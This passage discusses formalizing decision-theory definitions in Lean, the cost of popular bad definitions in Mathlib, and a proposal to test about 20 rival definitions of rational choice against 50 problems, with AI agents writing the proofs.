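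A bad definition does more harm when more people have used it. Wiedijk lost only two days when he abandoned his first attempt, whereas Mathlib's contributors had to change definitions that many other proofs relied on. Once a definition is popular, people may also be less willing to try others, even if it fits their theory badly.

The PFR and Fermat's Last Theorem projects avoided most of this trouble because mathematicians had agreed on the concepts in the theorems' statements long before anyone formalized the proofs. Researchers also agree on the concepts in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Arrow's theorem, although they still state Arrow's theorem in many slightly different ways. Decision theorists have not reached that kind of agreement about counterfactuals.

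A project could still formalize rival definitions side by side without choosing an official one. Suppose it had 20 definitions of rational choice and 50 test problems, including Newcomb's problem. Supporters of each theory would first have to confirm that its Lean definition matches what they mean. Then, for each of the 1,000 combinations, a volunteer would prove what the definition recommends or that it gives no answer. If supporters found an answer unacceptable, they could publish a revised definition beside the original, and volunteers would work through the same 50 problems again.

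AI agents could probably write many of these proofs, so people would need to give more attention to the definitions and test problems than to the proofs. The LessWrong user who found so little game theory in Mathlib wrote that it looked like "last call for formalizing question statements" for readers who wanted AI-written proofs in theoretical alignment.
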